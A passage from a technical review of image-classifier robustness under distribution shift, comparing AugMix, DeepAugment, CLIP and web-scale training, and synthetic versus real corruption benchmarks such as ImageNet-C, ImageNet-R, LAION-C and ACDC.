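$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x_{\text{orig}} + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\mathrm{chain}_i(x_{\text{orig}})$$

A long chain of operations quickly ruins a photo. Averaging several short chains produces varied images that still show the object.

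AugMix also changes what the network is trained to do. The procedure runs twice per photo, which gives the network three versions to classify, the original and two altered ones. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(p_{\text{orig}}, y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_{\text{orig}};\, p_{1};\, p_{2}).$$

The first term is the usual penalty for a wrong answer on the original photo with label $y$. The second, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how far the network's three predictions lie from their average. It is zero when all three agree, so the network learns to give the same answer for a photo and its altered versions. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term.

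DeepAugment, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced together with the four datasets, distorts the training photos with two neural networks that turn one image into another. One was built for compressing photos and the other for raising their resolution. DeepAugment damages these networks, for example by flipping the sign of some weights, setting others to zero, or disturbing the signals between layers. A photo that passes through a damaged network still shows the same object, but with distortions that no simple filter would produce. In the pseudocode, the damage has a 5% chance of changing with each new photo. Each network produces a distorted copy of the whole training set, and the classifier trains on both copies and the originals.

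The team did not choose the kinds of damage carefully. A variant that uses small networks with random weights did about as well as the standard version on ImageNet-R (57.6% error against 57.8%).

### Renditions and real blur

The table gives the error rates that Hendrycks and colleagues report. Each row except the first and last is a ResNet-50 with one change to its training or architecture.

| Model | Ordinary photos | Simulated blur | Real blur | ImageNet-R |
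| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 65% | 58.7% | 63.9% |
| Speckle noise | 24.2% | 62% | 56.9% | 62.1% |
| Style transfer | 25.4% | 61% | 56.7% | 58.5% |
| AugMix | 22.5% | 54% | 54.4% | 58.9% |
| DeepAugment | 23.3% | 55% | 54.2% | 57.8% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2% | 45% | 51.7% | 53.2% |
| Adversarial training | 46.2% | 74% | 71.6% | 68.6% |
| Self-attention layers | 22.4% | 62% | 56.5% | 63.2% |
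| Pre-training on 14 million photos | 22.4% | 59% | 54.8% | 62.8% |
| ResNet-152 (a larger network) | 21.7% | 58% | 54.3% | 58.7% |

Style transfer repaints training photos in the style of artworks. Self-attention layers help a network relate distant parts of an image to each other.

On ImageNet-R, the two augmentations together cut the error by 10.7 points. Better standard accuracy doesn't explain the gain, because the error on ordinary photos of the same 200 categories barely changed (7.9% before, 8.0% after). Speckle noise, the simplest augmentation, cut the ImageNet-R error by only 1.8 points. A plain ResNet-152 did as well as a ResNet-50 with AugMix, so some single interventions helped no more than using a larger network.

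Hendrycks and colleagues also report the drop in accuracy from ordinary photos to renditions, but it is a poor measure of robustness. Adversarial training has the smallest drop in their table, 43.5 points, only because the model already got 25.1% of the ordinary photos wrong. It made more mistakes on renditions than the plain network did.

Every intervention that lowered error on ImageNet-C also lowered it on the Flickr photos with real blur. Adversarial training was the only intervention that raised error, and it did so on both. The ten models rank almost identically on simulated and real blur, with a rank correlation of about 0.94. The gains were smaller on real photos, though. DeepAugment and AugMix together removed 20 points of error on simulated blur and 7 on real blur.

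Hendrycks and colleagues did not fit a trend line for blurry photos, but their supplement allows a rough check of how much standard accuracy explains. The ResNet-152 makes 2.2 points fewer errors than the ResNet-50 on ordinary photos and 4.4 points fewer on real blur, or about two points on blur for each point of standard accuracy. By that rule:

- Self-attention should gain 3.0 points and gained 2.2. Pre-training should also gain 3.0 and gained 3.9. Their gains on blur are about what their standard accuracy predicts.
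- AugMix should gain 2.8 points and gained 4.3, a small excess.
- DeepAugment should gain 1.2 points and gained 4.5.
- The two augmentations together should lose 0.6 points and gained 7.0.

A trend line through two models is very crude, and the ordinary photos cover all 1,000 categories while the blurry ones cover only 100. Each blur score comes from 1,000 photos and has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so AugMix's excess over the line could be noise. The combined network's result is more convincing because that network was slightly worse than the plain one on ordinary photos but still much better on blurry ones. Its gain therefore can't be a side effect of higher standard accuracy.

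### Storefronts and clothing

On storefronts, the plain ResNet-50 misclassified 27.2% of the ordinary test photos. Photos from the older camera or earlier years raised the error rate by at most 1.4 points, so augmentation had little room to help. On French shops, the error rate roughly doubled to 56.7%. With augmentation, it ranged from 55.4% (AugMix) to 59.3% (style transfer). DeepAugment, the best single augmentation on ImageNet-C, reached 59.1%, which was worse than no augmentation.

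AugMix also had the lowest error on the North American photos. Augmentation barely changed the gap between the two places, which was 29.5 points without it and between 28.6 and 29.4 with it. The team tested only augmentations on this dataset because they could keep each version for just 30 days.

Hendrycks and colleagues note that French shops differ in architecture and storefront design, but they could find no obvious and consistent visual signs of the camera or the year. They suggest that augmentation may have failed because it mainly reduces reliance on texture, which isn't the problem with French shops, or because the available augmentations are too narrow to imitate a change in architecture.

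On clothing, most interventions improved scores on both the altered and the ordinary test photos. The plain network's average precision was 77.6 on the ordinary test set and 55.1 on average over the eight altered ones, a gap of 22.5 points. AugMix raised these scores to 80.4 and 57.3. Across all the interventions compared, the gap stayed between 22.1 and 23.4 points.

Even a dataset on which "nothing transfers" on average can contain a shift on which some methods help. On photos of clothes that nobody is wearing, pre-training raised the score from 50.5 to 63.0 and AugMix raised it to 57.3, far larger gains than on the ordinary photos. This test set accounts for about half of pre-training's average gain on the altered sets.

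### Taori and colleagues test the same models

Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment models to their testbed, so their results can be compared directly with those of Hendrycks and colleagues. With DeepAugment and AugMix, a ResNeXt-101 had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R and a ResNet-50 had 10.2. Hendrycks and colleagues found a raw gain of 10.7 points for a ResNet-50, so almost all of that gain remains after correcting for standard accuracy.

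The results differed on other natural tests. The same ResNet-50 had an effective robustness of −0.08 points on ImageNetV2, and the DeepAugment models had no effective robustness on ObjectNet. On single video frames, the DeepAugment models did about as well as models trained on several corruptions at once, which had gained a few points on YouTube frames. On ImageNet-C, their effective robustness was 14.2 points, compared with 13.3 for the network trained directly on four of its corruptions.

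Adversarial training looks better in this testbed than in the table above. One adversarially trained model, with layers that filter noise out of its internal signals, had an effective robustness of 22.7 points on ImageNet-R and was 5.7 points more accurate there than the same network without the intervention. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a different adversarially trained model, which did worse than its baseline. Results differ considerably between adversarial training methods, so one model is weak evidence about the others.

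The two groups therefore agree on most of the measurements. They disagree about what to conclude, for a few reasons.

Hendrycks and colleagues were arguing against an early version of the other paper. The first public version, from late 2019, had results only for ImageNetV2 and one of the video collections. Hendrycks and colleagues present ImageNet-R as clear evidence against the hypothesis that robustness interventions "cannot help with natural distribution shifts". A single good counterexample refutes that hypothesis, but not the later wording that there is "often little to no transfer", which allows for exceptions.

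They also disagree about how useful ImageNet-C is as a test. Hendrycks and colleagues call their results a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks. Their own evidence doesn't support a claim that strong, because someone who used ImageNet-C to choose an augmentation for French storefronts would have picked DeepAugment, which did worse there than no augmentation. Taori and colleagues had found that the average corruption score was a weak predictor of robustness to natural shifts in general.

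The two papers give nearly the same practical advice. Taori and colleagues want researchers to test robust models on natural shifts as well as synthetic ones. No method that Hendrycks and colleagues tried helped on every shift, so they recommend testing on several, including at least ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R for ImageNet models.

### Do gains transfer when the shifts disturb the same features?

A possible explanation for the mixed results is that an augmentation helps with a natural shift when both disturb the same image features. Networks trained on ImageNet rely heavily on texture. Paintings and toys have unusual textures, and blur destroys fine texture. AugMix and DeepAugment also scramble texture, so a network trained with them has to depend more on shape. Storefronts in France and half-hidden jackets have ordinary textures, so this training doesn't help with them.

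That account fits the four datasets well, but it's easy to call two shifts similar after seeing that a gain transferred, and some results fit it badly. Style transfer imitates artworks, yet it gained 5.4 points on ImageNet-R, less than DeepAugment's 6.1. On heavily hidden clothing, the closest match should have been an augmentation that deletes rectangles from photos, but it raised the score from 41.2 to 42.6, while style transfer raised it to 43.2. These differences are small, but they are the opposite of what we would expect if similarity alone mattered.

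Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured similarity independently of the outcome. They took a network trained in the ordinary way and used the activations in its last hidden layer as a description of an image. To describe an alteration $t$, they applied it to a sample of photos and averaged how much it changed these activations:

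$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big]$$

Two alterations are similar if they change the activations in the same direction by a similar amount, even if their code is unrelated. The distance between an augmentation scheme and a corruption is the distance from the corruption's average to the nearest of 100,000 alterations sampled from the scheme. Mintun and colleagues use the nearest one because a network needs only a few relevant examples. When they mixed two kinds of altered photos in training, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the photos contained that noise.

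They built 512 augmentation schemes from every combination of the nine simple operations used in AugMix, trained a network with each, and tested it on the fifteen corruptions of CIFAR-10. For twelve of the fifteen, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so closer augmentations tended to give fewer errors. Brightness was among the exceptions, perhaps because it is a single overall property that varies too much between photos to be captured easily in these activations.

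This finding also weakens a common safeguard, which is to exclude training augmentations that overlap with the test corruptions. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues removed from AugMix every operation that overlaps with ImageNet-C, including contrast and brightness changes, and used no noise or blur. But AugMix averages copies of a photo, and when each copy is shifted slightly, the result looks like motion blur. In a small experiment by Mintun and colleagues, geometric augmentation schemes substantially cut the error on motion blur although none contained blur, while colour-based schemes did not help. AugMix's gains on blur may partly come from this resemblance.

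To test how far the gains extend, the team wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least similar to ImageNet-C, including warps, sparkles and a checkerboard that hides parts of the photo. They made the new set as hard as ImageNet-C for an ordinary network. The table shows how many points each method cut from a ResNet-50's error on each set.

| Augmentation | Gain on ImageNet-C (points) | Gain on dissimilar corruptions (points) |
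| --- | --- | --- |
| AutoAugment (a learned mix of operations) | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in random squares) | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian, the narrowest method, lost almost all of its advantage, while the broader ones kept more than half. Mintun and colleagues also tested five models that rely mainly on other methods, such as different architectures and pre-training. These models' error on the new set ranged from 3.4 points lower than on ImageNet-C to 1.1 points higher, which suggests that the new set isn't simply harder.

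The remaining gains varied widely between corruptions. DeepAugment and AugMix together reduced error by 31 points on one kind of patterned noise but by only about 2 on dark sparkles. Without two of the ten new corruptions, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have done no better than a model trained without augmentation. Mintun and colleagues compare the augmentations to a training set and the corruptions to a test set, and point out that fifteen examples make a tiny test set. They recommend keeping a separate group of dissimilar corruptions for the final test.

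Mintun and colleagues propose that similarity also explains why Hendrycks's and Taori's results conflict, since the two groups used different synthetic and natural shifts. They did not test this on real photos, and their measure is hard to apply to them because it compares the same photo before and after a change. A painting of a lighthouse from Flickr, for example, has no unaltered original. One could instead compare the average activations of two collections, but the collections would also differ in their objects and backgrounds.

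Later work supports parts of the explanation. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on a mix of real photos and images from a generative model, and repainted some of them in the style of artworks. On CIFAR-100, repainting half of the generated images made them less like real ones, raising a standard measure of the difference from 3.3 to 13.1. Yet accuracy and robustness to corruptions peaked when they repainted 40% to 50% of the images, so training images don't have to look realistic to be useful. This fits the idea that scrambled texture pushes a network towards shape, although the tests again used synthetic corruptions.

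*From Snow to Rain* (2026) compares AugMix, under snow and rain, with methods that learn the change from data. It argues that learned changes resemble real conditions more closely than hand-written ones, which would help if transfer depends on that similarity.

Other researchers now try to rule out similarity between training and test changes as an explanation for robustness. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) describes two versions of a classifier for spotting anomalous images, one trained with zoom and brightness changes in the same ranges as the test and the other with neither. The first did better on unaltered images, but the paper bases its robustness claims on the second because the first version's robustness "could come from its overlap with the test perturbations".

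## Training on larger and more varied image collections

Most of the interventions described so far kept ImageNet's 1.2 million labelled photos and changed how a network learned from them. The main exception in 2020 was training on more data, but Taori and colleagues found its gains small and unreliable. A year later, OpenAI's CLIP beat the baseline by a wide margin on the same kind of natural-shift tests. OpenAI had not designed CLIP around synthetic tests. Its only augmentation was a random square crop, so any noise or blur in its training images was already in the photos collected from the internet.

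### How CLIP learns from captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and accompanying text from the internet, without labelling the images by hand. They searched for texts containing any of 500,000 words and phrases and kept at most 20,000 pairs per search term, so that common subjects would not greatly outnumber rare ones.

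CLIP has two networks. One turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers) and the other does the same for a text, and both vectors have length 1. In training, CLIP receives $N = 32{,}768$ pairs at a time and has to match each image with its own caption. Write $I_i$ for the vector of image $i$ and $T_j$ for the vector of caption $j$. Their similarity is $s_{ij} = e^{t}\, I_i \cdot T_j$, where $t$ is a number that CLIP also learns and that controls how strongly small differences count. The loss for image $i$ is

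$$\ell_i = -\ln \frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}}}.$$

The loss for an image is close to zero when the image's vector lies much closer to the vector of its own caption than to those of the other 32,767. A second term does the same for matching each caption to its image, and the total loss averages the two. An earlier version was trained to predict every word of a caption, but it learned to recognise ImageNet's categories about twelve times more slowly.

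After this training, CLIP can sort photos into categories the user chooses later. The user writes a sentence such as "A photo of a lighthouse" for each category, and CLIP picks the category whose text vector is closest to the photo's vector. This is called *zero-shot* classification because the model is given no labelled examples of the task. The wording affects accuracy. The name "crane" alone could mean a bird or a machine, and ImageNet contains both. Using the sentence instead of the name alone raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging over 80 different sentences added another 3.5.

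The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, matching the original ResNet-50, without training on any of ImageNet's labelled photos. However, Radford and colleagues repeatedly checked their progress on full validation sets during development, so the test was less blind than "zero-shot" suggests.

### The gain on natural shifts

The team tested CLIP on seven natural shifts: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, the two video collections and ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings of ImageNet's categories. A ResNet-101, which matches the best CLIP model on ImageNet, makes five times as many mistakes on these tests as on ImageNet's validation photos. All the zero-shot CLIP models were well above the baseline, and they shrank the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift by up to 75%. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) makes the same comparison on five of the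 shifts, with the same result.

According to Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while CLIP loses about 6. This result is the most surprising, because almost nothing had moved models off the linear trend between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 accuracy.

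CLIP has some of this advantage because it can classify images using the category names it is given. The YouTube frames include the category "person", which ImageNet lacks, so an ImageNet model has to pool its scores for baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver, whereas CLIP can use the word "person". Giving CLIP each test's own category names raised its average effective robustness by 5 points, mostly through large gains on a few datasets.

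CLIP lost almost all of its effective robustness when Radford and colleagues fitted a new final layer to ImageNet's labelled training photos, leaving the image network unchanged. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain they equate with about three years of progress in the field. Accuracy also rose on ImageNetV2, but it barely changed on video and fell by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R.

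Most of the lost effective robustness reflects the much higher ImageNet accuracy, which raises the accuracy that the baseline predicts under shift. Average accuracy under shift fell only slightly, so someone who wants correct answers on both ordinary photos and drawings might well prefer the refitted model.

Radford and colleagues compared robustness only on natural shifts, so their main results don't show whether a good score on synthetic corruptions would have predicted CLIP's gain. The closest later evidence is in *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025), which tested 58 vision models and found that average accuracy on ImageNet-C stayed near or above 60%. Many of those models had been trained on web-scale collections and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. Fitting CLIP to ImageNet removed most of its effective robustness on natural shifts. If corruption scores stay high after this step but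 the advantage on natural shifts is lost, ImageNet-C would have been a poor guide to CLIP's gain, but neither study measured both on the same models.

### Which ingredient mattered

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways. Radford and colleagues had already found that the network's architecture and size did not affect its robustness. Fang and colleagues tested five remaining possible causes: the number of training images, their source, the captions, the sentences used at test time, and the matching loss.

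To isolate the effect of captions, the researchers needed images with both captions and labels. ImageNet's photos come largely from Flickr, so they traced 463,622 of its training photos to their original titles, descriptions and tags. This text contained the name of the photo's category in 94% of cases. They then trained one model to match the photos with their captions, as CLIP does, and another with the same image network design to predict the labels.

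When trained on all the photos, the caption model reached 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet and the label model reached 48.7%. A fair test of robustness therefore compares the caption model with label models that were trained on fewer photos and have similar ImageNet accuracy.

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Captions, all photos | 31.5% | 24.0% | 10.9% | 2.7% | 9.1% |
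| Labels, 30% of photos | 29.3% | 23.1% | 10.8% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| Labels, 40% of photos | 33.8% | 27.6% | 13.0% | 4.7% | 7.9% |

On the shifted tests, the first row beats the other two only on ObjectNet, by one to three points, which suggests that captions do not make models robust. Fang and colleagues also initialized the caption model with the text network from OpenAI's trained CLIP, which had learned from all 400 million captions. This improved accuracy but not effective robustness.

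Their other main experiment used YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million Flickr images with English titles or descriptions. CLIP models trained on it lie above the ImageNet baseline. The team compared one of them with a model that used almost no language. That model first learned from the images alone, by recognising that two altered copies of a photo come from the same photo, and then trained as an ordinary classifier on the 11% of images whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet category. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average under shift, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP. The two had similar effective robustness.

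The sentences used at test time and the matching loss also explained little of CLIP's robustness. Fang and colleagues tried over a hundred wordings, some made of random words. A few raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses had the same effect. Image-only methods trained on ImageNet with a similar matching loss stayed close to the baseline. To judge the effect of the number of images, they relied on earlier subsampling experiments, which used no datasets larger than ImageNet, although CLIP was trained on 400 million images.

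Fang and colleagues conclude by elimination that CLIP's robustness comes from its more diverse training images. Their experiments show that a model trained on YFCC differs from one trained on ImageNet, whatever the method, but they do not establish that diversity is the property of YFCC responsible. The role of captions is also disputed. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) attributes robustness to captions and notes that models trained with other caption-based losses are robust too. On its own, this is weak evidence for captions, since such models tend to learn from web images as well.

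### Had CLIP already seen the test?

A simpler explanation for CLIP's results on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch is that its training images came from the web, which contains many sketches, cartoons and blurry snapshots. These test sets are hard for a network trained only on photos, but they may not be a distribution shift for CLIP.

The simplest concern is that the training data contained copies of the test images. Radford and colleagues looked for such copies in 35 datasets and found a median overlap of 2.2%. The overlap rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. But a model could also benefit from training images that merely resemble the test images, which a search for copies would miss.

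OpenAI has not released CLIP's training set, so outside researchers use LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images on which others have trained versions of CLIP. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) used vectors from an existing CLIP model to measure how close each test image is to its nearest neighbour in the training data. Accuracy was higher on test images with closer neighbours, rising from 35% on sketches with no close neighbour in LAION to as much as 69% on sketches with a near-copy there.

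The researchers then removed LAION's advantage of containing images closer to the test set than ImageNet's. For each test image, they measured its similarity to its nearest neighbour in ImageNet and deleted every LAION image that was more similar. The remaining images were no closer to the test images than ImageNet's are. For ImageNet-Sketch, this removed 8.3 million of about 200 million images. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on the sketches, compared with 50.2% before. The same procedure for ImageNet-R cut accuracy there from 72.9% to 69.5%.

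These losses are modest. A model trained only on ImageNet with the pruned model's ImageNet accuracy of 68.3% would be expected to get about 14% of the sketches right, so the pruned model kept an advantage of about 30 points. The team concluded that close resemblance between training and test images explains only a small part of CLIP's performance.

Several of the same researchers later found a gap in this argument. Deleting the images nearest to a sketch of a dog leaves sketches of many other things in the collection, and a network can learn from those what drawings look like. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) estimates that at least 6.4% of the pruned collection still consisted of renditions. The 2023 paper had raised this possibility, but removing every rendition requires a way to recognise one, and some images, such as a photo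 of a tattooed arm, are hard to classify.

For the 2024 experiment, the researchers classified images by texture. Images with fine, realistic texture counted as photos, those with flat or simplified texture as renditions, and mixtures as ambiguous. The researchers labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand, trained classifiers on most of these labels, and accepted only classifications confident enough to be right 98% of the time. This produced collections of 57 million photos and 16 million renditions. They then trained CLIP models from scratch on collections of the same size but different content. The photo column in the table averages five tests, including ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, and the rendition column averages seven tests of drawings, paintings and similar images.

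| 57 million training images | Accuracy on photo tests | Accuracy on rendition tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photos only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| Photos, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |
| Photos, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 36.9% | 41.5% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.6% | 40.7% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by almost half. The test sets also contained some images of the wrong kind, such as photos in ImageNet-R. On cleaned versions, the photos-only model scored 17.8% and the model trained on the random sample scored 39.6%. The 17.8% may be slightly too high, because a classifier that is right 98% of the time could leave about a million images that aren't plain photos in the training set. The pattern held for collections of 4 million to 57 million images, so nothing suggests that more photos alone would close the gap.

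Mayilvahanan and colleagues write in the 2024 paper that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalizing to new domains. This is a fair summary for renditions but not for the photo tests, on which the photos-only model did as well as the others. On ImageNet-A, ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, it also had about the same effective robustness as a model trained on unfiltered LAION images. Something in LAION's photos, rather than its drawings, therefore makes models more robust than ImageNet's photos do. The cause could still be familiarity with images like those in the tests, since LAION's photos may include many cluttered rooms and odd camera angles, which nobody in these experiments removed.

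The two studies are consistent if a network can combine what it learns from photos of dogs with what it learns from drawings of other things. The later experiments support this in part. Models trained on more photos needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions, but a small number of renditions helped more than a much larger number of extra photos. Augmentation likewise helped most when it included something close to the test condition. Web-scale datasets contain such examples even when no one selects them deliberately.

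### A baseline for models with different training data

Models trained on other images tend to look robust when ImageNet is the only standard test. To correct for this, Shi and colleagues propose using a standard test for each training source. If a model scores $x$ on ImageNet and $y$ on a test set drawn from LAION, its expected accuracy under the shift is

$$\beta(x, y) = \mathrm{expit}\big(w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y) + b\big).$$

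On logit axes this is a plane instead of a line, and effective robustness is a model's height above the plane. LAION has no category labels, so the team built a LAION test set by matching captions to ImageNet category names. They fitted the plane to 107 models trained on ImageNet, on 15 million LAION images, or on mixtures of the two.

The LAION models' average effective robustness over four natural shifts was 5.96 points when ImageNet was the only standard test and zero when both tests were used. On ImageNet-R, ImageNet accuracy alone explained 22% of the variation between models, while accuracy on both tests explained 98%. Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are no more robust than standard classifiers.

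Part of this result follows from the method. The LAION models helped determine the plane, and the second test score gives the regression a measure of how much a model has learned from LAION, the factor under study. The team also tested models left out of the fit, which is a better check. For OpenCLIP models trained on LAION, the average fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, although 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R.

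The meaning of a zero also depends on the images in the second test. LAION contains many renditions, so a test set drawn from it presumably contains some too. Controlling for accuracy on that test would then partly control for skill at recognising drawings. A zero would mean that the model recognises drawings about as well as expected of a model trained on them, not that it is any worse at recognising them. This interpretation agrees with the 2024 filtering experiment.

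WiSE-FT models, which average the weights of a CLIP model before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet, kept some effective robustness under the stricter measure. The LAION-trained versions were still 4.7 points above the plane on average, and 10.2 points above it on ImageNet-Sketch. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from this because it isn't clear what counts as an averaged model's training data. They also note that the measure requires full knowledge of the training data, so it can't be applied to models whose makers keep that data private.

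### LAION-C

Synthetic tests have the same problem with familiarity. Li and colleagues searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found images with similar noise, blur, weather and digital damage. A good ImageNet-C score from a model trained on such data may therefore mean only that the model has practised. Their replacement, LAION-C, uses six distortions that are meant to be too strange for the web:

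- *Mosaic* rebuilds the photo from small tiles, each of them another picture of a similar colour.
- *Glitched* shifts strips of the photo sideways and displaces its colours.
- *Vertical lines* redraws the photo as bent line segments.
- *Geometric shapes* covers it with overlapping circles, squares and stars.
- *Stickers* pastes patches of other images over it.
- *Luminance checkerboard* brightens and darkens alternate squares.

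The team applied each distortion at five strengths to 273 photos in each of 16 broad categories, such as bird, boat and chair, which makes about 131,000 test images. They used few categories so that people could take the same test.

Li and colleagues offer two numerical arguments that LAION-C is less familiar than ImageNet-C. The first is that LAION-C is about 70 from LAION, and ImageNet-C about 40, on a standard measure of the distance between image collections, computed from a CLIP model's activations. The second, that models perform worse on LAION-C, is much weaker. The team had discarded simpler distortions that models handled well, and had set the highest strength so that either people or a standard vision transformer could only guess. LAION-C would therefore be hard even if its images were familiar.

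LAION-C separates models that ImageNet-C no longer separates. Across nine models trained on a LAION collection of two billion images, accuracy on LAION-C had a standard deviation of about 27 points, compared with an average of about 10 on other common robustness tests. In the same study, 19 people classified distorted images in a laboratory, in 11,400 trials, and the best models matched or beat the best participants.

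Hendrycks and Dietterich chose their corruptions because they occur in real photos, so a model trained on a large share of the web's photos has probably seen them. Li and colleagues deliberately chose corruptions for LAION-C that do not occur in real photos, which makes it a better test of how a model handles something new but gives less reason to expect that a gain on it will carry over to unedited images. A method that helps with mosaics and stickers might also help with a new camera or country, or it might fail to transfer, as noise training did on ImageNetV2.

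### What "natural" can mean for such models

A test set is natural if its images are unedited, regardless of the model being tested, but whether it is a distribution shift depends on both the test set and the model's training data. ImageNet-Sketch is a severe natural shift for a ResNet trained on ImageNet but a much smaller one for CLIP, which was trained on more varied images.

By contrast, CLIP gets only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST right, a very easy dataset on which a simple statistical model applied directly to the pixels does better. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data and found almost nothing that looked like these digits. In their view, CLIP does little to fix the brittleness of deep learning, and the approach rests on the hope that "all data will be effectively in-distribution". CLIP also did poorly at classifying satellite images, detecting tumours in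 tissue images, recognising German traffic signs and estimating the distance to the nearest car. Those failures are harder to interpret, because the task may be as unfamiliar as the images.

ObjectNet came out after OpenAI had assembled CLIP's training set, so CLIP can't have been trained on its photos. The training set may still have included thousands of similar photos, such as ones of chairs lying on their sides.

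Showing that a web-scale model is robust to a natural shift requires evidence about its training data as well as a test score. The most convincing evidence so far comes from removing one kind of image and retraining, as the 2024 study did with renditions. That was feasible because people can mostly agree on what a drawing is and because researchers could search LAION. Photos from an unfamiliar country or camera would be much harder to remove, since a classifier would first have to recognise them. If a model's training data is private, only its developer can run the experiment.

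## Simulated and real bad weather in driving scenes

The image tests so far asked for one label per photo, but driving software needs a label for every part of the scene, in fog and darkness as well as in clear daylight. Researchers can add simulated snow to a street photo or photograph streets in real snow, so driving scenes allow a fairly direct comparison of simulated and real versions of the same shift.

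### The task and the two sets of photos

In *semantic segmentation*, a model assigns every pixel of a photo to a category such as road, pedestrian or sky. The usual score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For one category $c$,

$$\mathrm{IoU}_c = \frac{\text{pixels that both the model and the annotators assign to } c}{\text{pixels that the model, the annotators or both assign to } c}.$$

Suppose annotators marked 100 pixels as pedestrian, the model marked 80, and 60 pixels are in both groups. The union is 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 pixels, so the IoU for pedestrians is 60/120 = 50%. The mIoU is the average IoU over all categories, so pedestrians count as much as road even when they cover far fewer pixels.

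Many segmentation models are trained on Cityscapes, a set of 5,000 photos taken in ordinary weather in 50 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool built a bad-weather counterpart, the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences, described in *ACDC* (2021). They found fog, rain, snow or darkness in only 1,346 of 10,000 labelled photos from BDD100K, another driving dataset, whereas every photo in ACDC shows one of these conditions. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, counts 1,000 ACDC photos each for fog, rain and snow and 1,006 for night, all from Switzerland. ACDC's labels use 19 of Cityscapes' categories, so a model trained on Cityscapes can be tested on ACDC without further training.

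Each ACDC photo is paired with a clear-weather photo of roughly the same view, which annotators used to label regions that the weather obscured. The clear-weather photos would also help separate the effect of weather from that of place, since ACDC includes Swiss highways and countryside as well as towns. But as *BTSeg* (2023) notes, the original dataset has labels only for the bad-weather photos, so someone would have to label the clear-weather ones before scoring a model on them.

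### How closely simulated and real scores agreed

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, trained models on Cityscapes and tested them on both simulated and real corruptions. The simulated test applied the fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions, all at the middle strength, to Cityscapes' validation photos. The real test was ACDC. The models were 26 combinations of a segmentation architecture and a backbone (the part of the network that extracts features from the image), from the 2015 UNet to the 2023 InternImage. The table shows the correlations between simulated and real mIoU across models, with their squares in the last column.

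| Simulated condition | Real condition | Correlation | Share of variation explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of all fifteen | ACDC | 0.759 | 58% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 75% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 46% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 12% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 7% |

Using each model's worst score among the fifteen corruptions instead of the average gave a slightly higher correlation with ACDC.

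Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for real conditions, though not for every type of weather, and that researchers "do not need to go into the wild" for shifted photos. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger benchmark from the same group, repeats the comparison and reaches the same broad conclusion. It counts even the weak positive correlations for fog and brightness as support for simulating corruptions.

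Choosing a model for night driving by its score on the brightness corruption would be little better than guessing. This isn't surprising, because the brightness corruption makes a photo lighter, while night makes it darker and adds headlights and reflections. The fog corruption doesn't account for distance, but real fog hides distant objects more than near ones.

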